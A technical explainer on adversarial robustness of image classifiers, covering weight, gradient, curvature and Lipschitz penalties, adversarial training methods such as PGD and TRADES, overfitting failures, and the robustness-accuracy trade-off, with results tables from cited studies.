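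This result is weaker than it sounds because the training examples share one budget, whereas in the threat model for adversarial examples every input has its own. With 10,000 training examples, a shared budget of c allows an average change of only c/10,000 per example. If each example could move by c, the corresponding penalty could be up to 10,000 times as strong. An engineer therefore can't treat a support vector machine's penalty strength as the perturbation budget it withstands.

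Xu and colleagues also point out that using a standard penalty means assuming disturbances of equal size in every direction. Standardising the features first means assuming larger disturbances in the features that vary more. The penalty is realistic only to the extent that actual disturbances match the assumed ones.

### Why small weights are not enough in deep networks

In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit changes the score by that feature's weight. In a deep network, the responses of successive layers multiply. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and every weight is 0.01, raising all the inputs by the same small amount raises every output by ten times that amount. Five such layers can magnify a change 100,000 times, although no weight exceeds 0.01.

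Making all the weights before a batch normalisation step ten times smaller does not change the network's output, because the step scales the values back up. A penalty on those weights therefore does not by itself limit how the network responds to an attack.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a network only on unaltered ImageNet photographs, using a recipe that included weight decay, a close relative of the L2 penalty. The network still had 0.00% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a single brightness step per pixel.

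### Penalising the input gradient

If ∇J is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input features, a small change δ raises the loss by about δ·∇J, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise it by at most about ε‖∇J‖₁. This is the linear argument again, with the gradient in place of the weights. Oberman interprets both adversarial training and adding random noise to training images as forms of gradient regularisation.

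Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the gradient explicitly. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, to minimise

0.8·J + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇J‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The network receives pixel values divided by a standard deviation σ of 0.225, so ε/σ is the budget in the network's own units. Training uses only unaltered images and runs no attack. It does require differentiating the gradient itself, which makes each step about two and a half times as slow as standard training. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet with AutoAttack:

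| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training (three-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the usual budget, took 63% of the computing time, and lost slightly less clean accuracy (6.4 points against 7.0). The two methods performed almost equally well at the two smaller budgets, but that comparison favours the penalty because the adversarially trained network was trained for a budget of 4/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 gained about one point of robust accuracy and lost about 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

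Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the activation function, the non-linear step after each layer. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner. The gradient jumps there, which makes a penalty on it hard to minimise. Under the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 16.9% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLU, but 60.3% and 30.0% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training worked about equally well with both, reaching 59.5% clean and 31.6% robust accuracy with ReLU and 59.3% and 32.6% with GELU. Adding the penalty to an older network without replacing its activation function may therefore greatly reduce its accuracy.

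A small input gradient does not guarantee robustness. The penalty measures the gradient only at the unaltered image, and the loss may rise steeply a short distance away. The gradient can also be small because of masking. When a model is nearly certain of the right class, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes even if the scores respond strongly to the input, as happened in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested.

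A standard ResNet-50 tested by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues seems to show gradient masking. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those. The gradient's average size was 0.03 on the images where PGD failed and about 3,000 where it succeeded. Masking is a less likely explanation for the penalised Swin Transformer's 51.58%, because that figure comes from AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

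A Jacobian penalty removes the dependence on confidence by penalising the response of the scores instead of the loss. The Jacobian is the table of all the rates ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ at which each class score changes with each feature, and the usual penalty is the sum of their squares:

R = Σ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)².

A Jacobian penalty is still a local measure and guarantees nothing away from the training images. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network per class, so 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, though it can be estimated from random combinations of the class scores instead. There is little evidence that the penalty works on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list Jacobian penalties among the earlier methods with inconclusive or poor results on such datasets, but did not test one themselves. Training can also be unstable. *On Connections between Regularizations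 for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) reports that some multi-class CIFAR-10 models broke down numerically even with a penalty strength of 0.1.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a newer method that finds the input directions to which a network is most sensitive without differentiating with respect to the input, and recalculates them at every training step. The training takes as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. The method suits small ℓ2 budgets, but multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large ones. Adversarial examples transferred from other models were considerably less effective against the regularised network than examples made for it directly. This is some evidence against masking, since a masked model often shows the opposite pattern.

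### Penalising curvature

Gradient penalties rely on the loss being nearly straight around each image. Curvature measures how far it departs from a straight line, that is, how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied its effect on a two-class problem by approximating the loss with a quadratic function. Let g be the size of the gradient, c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier then has a length of at least

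(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this bound is close to 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero. It falls to 0.73 at ν = 1 and 0.5 at ν = 4, so with the same gradient, the attacker may need a change only half as large. The bound applies to the quadratic approximation, not the network itself, so it doesn't certify any prediction.

Their penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away in direction z:

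R = (1/h²) · average of ‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖².

Every direction requires another backward pass. To save computing, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use only directions in which the curvature tends to be high. They then tested the result on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network and measure | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
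| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On the smaller network, the penalty gave 1.8 points higher clean accuracy than adversarial training but 7.4 points lower robust accuracy. On the larger network, adversarial training had higher clean and robust accuracy. The robust figures predate AutoAttack and are probably somewhat too high.

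The study is more useful for explaining what adversarial training does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training a finished network on adversarial examples for a few more rounds greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. When the loss is nearly straight, a one-step attack such as FGSM does almost as much damage as a twenty-step attack. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% against FGSM and 0.2% against 20-step PGD, while the retrained network's was 61.0% and 56.9%.

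This finding seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The two are compatible because a straight loss surface is dangerous mainly when it is steep, so a low-curvature network also needs a small gradient to be robust.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A limit on the Lipschitz constant is the only one of these methods that comes with a proof. A network f, which turns an input into a list of class scores, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

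‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs. Let M be the margin, the gap between the score of the right class and the next highest score. If an attacker changes the input by a length r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·Lr. He therefore can't change the label as long as

r < M / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 1, no input change shorter than 0.71 can alter the network's prediction. This guarantee holds for any attack, including those not yet invented, and checking it takes one ordinary run of the network.

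Dividing every score by a constant leaves the certified distance unchanged, because it reduces M and L by the same factor (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*). To increase that distance, the limit has to apply during training, so that the network learns a different function.

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable. Engineers instead calculate one for each layer and multiply them, which gives an upper bound. That bound can be very loose, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that most recent methods avoid this by using orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so each layer has a constant of exactly 1 and the product can be tight. Keeping the matrices orthogonal has added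 a lot of computation to training. Hu and colleagues reduced the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications per matrix update.

Chiron and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different limits, and compared the results with standard and adversarial training. AutoAttack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The certified column gives the share of test images that are correctly classified and provably safe at a much smaller ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14.

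| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 0.5) | Certified accuracy (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95% | 0.28% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |

The network with L = 1 underfits. Its scores can change only slowly between one image and another, so it can't separate similar images that belong to different classes. Tightening the limit from 4 to 1 lost 15 points of clean accuracy and also lowered both measures of robustness, since an image the network misclassifies before any attack counts as a failure in all three columns. Past a certain strength, strengthening a penalty further doesn't improve robustness. Raising the limit from 4 to 128 increases clean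 accuracy by about 10 points but lowers robust accuracy by 19.

Adversarial training did better against AutoAttack than any of these limits. It had about the same clean accuracy as the network with L = 32 and was 20 points more robust, but it provides no proof of robustness. The limits do provide one, but it is of little use when they are loose. With L = 128, the network withstood AutoAttack on a third of the images, but the certificate covered fewer than one in a hundred, even at the smaller budget.

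Chiron and colleagues propose a method that chooses L automatically, tightening the limit when the network is overconfident and relaxing it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, with 86.6% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy. The engineer does not have to search over many values of L, but the method picks the value that makes the confidence figures reliable, which is not necessarily the most robust one.

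Larger networks have reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 36/255 budget. Doubling the network's size and adding computer-generated training images raised these figures to 92.7% and 81.7%. That clean accuracy is close to that of the standard network in the table, although the standard network is far smaller and had no extra images. ImageNet remains much harder. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, while the standard Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 84.19% clean accuracy. Part of that gap comes from the architecture, but the Lipschitz limit restricts which architectures can be used. Attention, the central operation of most transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound, so Hu and colleagues had to replace it.

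Training time is no longer the main obstacle. The one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes for each pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier certified network with 86 million parameters.

The certified budgets are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by one brightness step produces an ℓ2 change of √3072/255, or about 55/255, which exceeds the certified budget of 36/255. The certificates therefore don't cover an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1/255, let alone the usual 8/255. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. An earlier Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

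### Label smoothing and dropout

Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by changing the training targets. The right class might get 91% instead of 100%, with 1% going to each of nine others. Mixup and CutMix also produce soft targets. Mixup blends two training images, while CutMix pastes part of one into the other, and both divide the label between the two images. Several studies reported that these methods made networks more robust as well as more accurate.

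*Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) offers an explanation of why soft targets can make attacks harder. A network's last layer classifies a feature vector, the list of numbers computed by the earlier layers, mainly by its direction. Training with hard targets produces longer vectors, because these push the class scores further apart. Soft targets make the vectors shorter and point them more directly at the centre of their class, where they are harder to push over a boundary. However, Park and colleagues measured attack success with the one-step FGSM, which is a weak test.

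The gains nearly vanish under AutoAttack, a stronger test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chiron and colleagues, label smoothing raised clean accuracy from 92.95% to 93.11% and robust accuracy from 0.28% to 0.57%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also included mixup and label smoothing in their ImageNet training recipe, and their standard network had no robust accuracy. These methods have little downside and can improve ordinary accuracy, but they protect too little to count as defences.

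Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. No test appears to isolate its effect under AutoAttack or a comparable attack. Engineers normally turn dropout off when they deploy the model, which leaves the attacker with an ordinary fixed network and usable gradients. If they leave it on, the attacker can average out the randomness, as Athalye and colleagues did with other random defences.

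## How does adversarial training work, and what does it protect against?

Adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against its current weights. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) still ranks it as the most effective empirical defence, meaning one supported by tests but not by proof. The method protects best against attacks of the kind and size used in training, and it takes several times as much computing as standard training.

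### The objective and the training loop

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the most damaging permitted change to each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here J is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker looks for the permitted change that maximises the loss, and the engineer trains the model to minimise that maximum. If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero for an example, no permitted change could fool the model on it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made this min-max objective the usual starting point for deep networks.

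Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. FGSM takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J).

The gradient ∇J is with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. Every feature therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

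xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ))).

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, if a step takes a pixel that started at brightness 100 to 109, projection returns it to 108.

One round of adversarial training with PGD goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the input features, and move each feature by α in the direction of its sign.
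3. Project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient for the weights on the altered examples, and update the weights as in standard training.

For CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models* generated each adversarial example in seven steps, changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels per step and by no more than 8 in total. Training needs a new adversarial example each time an image comes up again, because the weights have changed since the last one.

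Step 5 treats the altered example as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a typical network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

There is also good evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models* reports restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. A much more damaging change could still exist at an isolated point that gradients do not lead to.

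### One step by hand

Take logistic regression with weights w = (2, −1) and a single training example, x = (0.6, 0.2), with label y = +1. The margin y(w·x) is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−margin)) = 0.313.

To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the gradient's signs are (−, +). With ε = 0.3, FGSM gives

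x′ = (0.6 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0.3) = (0.3, 0.5).

The margin falls to 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the loss rises to 0.644.

For this loss, a weight update with learning rate 1 adds y·x′/(1 + e^margin) to the weights. The factor 1/(1 + e^0.1) is 0.475, so

w = (2 + 0.475 × 0.3, −1 + 0.475 × 0.5) = (2.14, −0.76).

The worst-case margin is now 2.14 × 0.3 − 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.26, up from 0.1. An ordinary training step on the unaltered example would have produced weights of (2.16, −0.95) and a worst-case margin of 0.18. The adversarial step also reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 2.90, while the ordinary step would have increased it to 3.11.

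A linear model needs only one attack step, because the best direction is the same everywhere. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the worst-case loss directly as

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)).

For the original weights the exponent is −1.0 + 0.3 × 3 = −0.1, which again gives 0.644.

Feng and Paudice also analyse training over many such steps, when a straight boundary can separate the classes even under attack. With any constant step size, the weights turn very slowly towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. In a two-point example, the distance from that direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps. That ratio is still 0.19 after a million steps.

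### What it achieves on CIFAR-10

Waseda, Chang and Echizen, in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, which they presented at ICLR in 2025, compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 82.45% | 50.04% |

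Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 11.7 points but raised the share of images it classified correctly under attack from zero to half.

The slides with these figures do not name the attack. In the paper, Waseda and colleagues report 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The 50.04% may therefore come from a weaker attack, and a buyer should not read it as an AutoAttack score.

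### TRADES and its weight

PGD training uses only altered images. TRADES, a variant by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses both versions of each image and minimises

J(x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of D(p(x), p(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second term, p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model assigns to x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat a 70% probability of "cat", and an attack lowers this to 55%. The first term penalises the missing 30%, and the second penalises the change from 70% to 55%. If the model instead wrongly labels the cat "dog", with the same probabilities before and after the attack, the second term is zero.

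The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much a changed prediction matters relative to a wrong one. At β = 0 only the ordinary loss remains. As β grows without limit, the model tends to give every input the same answer, since that answer never changes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
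|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1 point and reduced clean accuracy by 2. An engineer can therefore use β to balance the two kinds of accuracy, but has little reason to set it very high.

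The attack in TRADES has to start from a slightly altered image because the two predictions are identical at the original image. There, D is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient gives no direction to follow.

In Waseda and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 81.25% clean accuracy and 48.54% robust accuracy. Compared with PGD training, its robust accuracy was about 6 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.5 points lower.

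### Label leaking

When FGSM creates an adversarial example, it uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. A network trained on enough of these examples can learn to infer the label from the pattern instead of the picture.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, discovered this label leaking when they trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images. The classifier correctly labelled 76.6% of clean photographs and 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered by up to 8 brightness levels, so the attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

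Making the adversarial examples without the true label removed label leaking. The one-step attack instead pushed each image towards the class that the network rated least likely. Clean accuracy was then 77.3%, and accuracy on the altered images was a more plausible 73.4%. Multi-step attacks also avoid label leaking, probably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict.

### Catastrophic overfitting

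One-step training can also fail suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network's robustness to multi-step attacks drops to almost nothing, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while it still resists FGSM.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the failure its name and found that small details of the attack could trigger it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and tested them with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times, at 8/255:

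| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy gives no warning. The two networks without any robustness look as good as the others on ordinary images.

In one run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks had been similar before the collapse but became unrelated. The one-step attack no longer found harmful changes,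 so the network was in effect training on clean images.

The collapse does not show up in a weak test because of gradient masking. The collapsed network had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD, although ten-step PGD defeated it.

Pan also explains that further training does not repair the damage because losing robustness barely changes the training loss. Moving the weights gradually from a robust average to their collapsed values changed the loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights, measure robustness to ten-step PGD after each epoch, and return to the average when robustness drops. On CIFAR-10, this prevented collapse in all four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas half the runs without it collapsed. The remedy is not enough for plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts, so Pan had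 to combine it with penalties that keep the predictions for clean and altered images close together.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern. It argues that the network overfits to the attack's pattern, which then acts as the trigger. The two explanations may be compatible, since Pan describes how the weights reach the collapsed state and this paper describes what the network has learned there.

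*SORA* (2026) reviews other remedies, including more random noise at the start, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on abnormal adversarial examples. These have made collapse rarer, but an engineer who trains with one-step attacks should still check every epoch with a multi-step attack.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower failure. After a certain point, the network keeps improving on adversarial examples made from its training images but gets worse on those made from new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

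| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. Engineers can easily miss the problem because standard training can usually continue for as long as possible without harm.

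The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means attacking a set of held-out images after each epoch and keeping the weights that do best on them. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several ways of varying the training images, but training to the end with these methods did not clearly beat early stopping.

Early stopping also changed the comparison between methods. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large advance on PGD training. With early stopping, PGD training reached 43.2%, while the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% if training ran to the end. Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test images, which slightly understates the error, but they did so for both methods.

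Lee and Chung trace robust overfitting to particular training images. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks using six methods and looked for images that every network misclassified even at its most robust epoch. For ResNet-18 they found 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their theory, which they prove for a simplified two-layer network, is that the network cannot find robust features in these images and eventually memorises their noise instead. This noise does not recur in new images, so robustness on them declines.

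Changing the attack used in training may also help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual inner maximisation with a different formulation of the attacker's problem. With this change, the weights from the end of training performed about as well as the best weights from any point in training.

### Training time

Standard training computes one gradient per batch. PGD training with N steps computes N more to make the adversarial examples, so it should take about N + 1 times as long. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that three-step training took 3.9 times as long as standard training, close to the estimate of 4. Ten-step training, which is common for CIFAR-10, should take about eleven times as long. The deployed model still runs at its normal speed.

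Faster hardware settings and better learning-rate schedules reduce the total time but not the ratio. Wong and colleagues cut seven-step training on CIFAR-10 from 80 hours in earlier work to 69 minutes, and FGSM training with the same improvements took 12 minutes.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. The figures below are averages of three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

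| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| LIET (one-step) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

LIET, which prevents collapse by removing label information during training, came within half a point of PGD's best robust accuracy in 37% of the training time, but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Averaging the weights in PGD training raised robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, while adding about 1% to the training time.

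One-step methods remain less dependable than PGD. ELLE, another one-step method, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly what one collapsed run out of three would produce. An engineer who can do only one training run may therefore prefer PGD.

### More data and larger models

*Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of earlier results that robust learning can need far more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple mathematical models. Labels are expensive, but the penalty in TRADES compares two predictions and never uses the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which a standard model first labels the extra images. The robust model then learns to predict those labels and to keep its predictions under attack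 close to the standard model's.

Researchers then began generating training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, but Pan and Yao report that leading robust models now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic ones. They warn that so much synthetic data may blur the line between training and test data and make the robustness estimates too optimistic. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences at the top of a leaderboard, but it does not show that the gains from synthetic data are false. Their own benchmark bans extra data, so it cannot measure those gains.

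Larger networks also help. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the permitted region around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. *Towards Deep Learning Models* reports that very small networks learned successfully with standard training but gave every image the same label under PGD training. In Waseda and colleagues' tests, replacing ResNet-18 with a much wider 34-layer network raised clean accuracy from 83.77% to 86.06% and AutoAttack accuracy from 42.42% to 46.26%. Lee and Chung's count of images that no network could learn robustly fell from 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, to 1,559 for the same wide network.

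A network's robustness depends on more than its size. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, cite earlier work in which shrinking the last part of a network made it more robust. They start adversarial training with a small network and add capacity as training proceeds. The final network had 21% fewer weights than a ResNet-18 and needed about the same amount of computation to run, but its accuracy against 20-step PGD was 56.94%, compared with 51.70% for the ResNet-18. A network grown to the same size as ResNet-18 reached 56.52%, so most of the gain came from the training method, which also included a way of stabilising the weights.

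### Attacks not used in training

A network trained with PGD resists other gradient attacks of the same size fairly well. The CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models*, trained with seven-step PGD, had 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Attacks generated on other models were less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% on those from a standard network.

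Training on one-step attacks does not carry over in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on their one-step attack, which had no label leaking, and then tested it with a multi-step version:

| Attack and budget (brightness levels) | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps, 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Many steps, 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
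| Many steps, 8 | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 47 points against the attack used in training, but by about 1 point against the stronger attack with the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained at a single fixed ε resisted only attacks with that ε, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 levels for each image. PGD training does not need a varied ε, because its networks did at least as well against attacks with smaller budgets than the one used in training.

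Adversarial training gave the following networks much less protection against perturbations larger than the training budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models* reports that its MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack at that budget, but accuracy dropped sharply just above it. The network that Eykholt and colleagues trained at the same budget had only 35% accuracy at 0.35.

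A change of norm can undo the protection too. Consider two linear classifiers with 100 features, each with a margin of 0.5 on some input. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, and classifier B puts 0.02 on every feature. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, as before, and an ℓ2 attack by up to ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights:

| Margin left after the attack | Classifier A | Classifier B |
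|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

ℓ∞ adversarial training favours classifier A, because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights. But the ℓ2 attacker can spend his whole budget on A's one important feature and change the answer, while B withstands the attack.

For images, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 prepares a network for changes of at most 8 levels per pixel value. But the usual ℓ2 test budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 levels, about 16 times as much.

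*Towards Deep Learning Models* reports good accuracy for its MNIST network against ℓ2 attacks as large as 4.5, but this is weak evidence of protection. Much smaller ℓ2 changes can turn a 4 into a real 9, so a network that keeps its answer at 4.5 may be ignoring changes that alter the correct label. The PGD attack may also have been too weak, because the network's learned thresholds make gradients less useful. Schott and colleagues' binarised network, which has such a threshold built in, withstood ℓ∞ attacks far better than ℓ2 attacks.

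Some changes do not fit a pixel budget. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it can change values near sharp edges by far more than 8 levels. Rice and colleagues note that researchers have extended adversarial training to such transformations and to several norms at once. The engineer still has to decide in advance which changes to include.

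## Why does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether it has to. In some problems it does, because the most accurate classifier relies on features that an attacker can reverse, and a robust classifier cannot use them. For the standard image datasets at their usual perturbation budgets, nobody has proved that a loss is unavoidable. At least part of the measured loss on these datasets comes from limited data, small networks and the way the networks learn.

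### A problem in which no classifier can have both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem with a provable trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each remaining feature is only weakly correlated with y and follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

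With 100 weak features and η = 0.3, each feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.3·y and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

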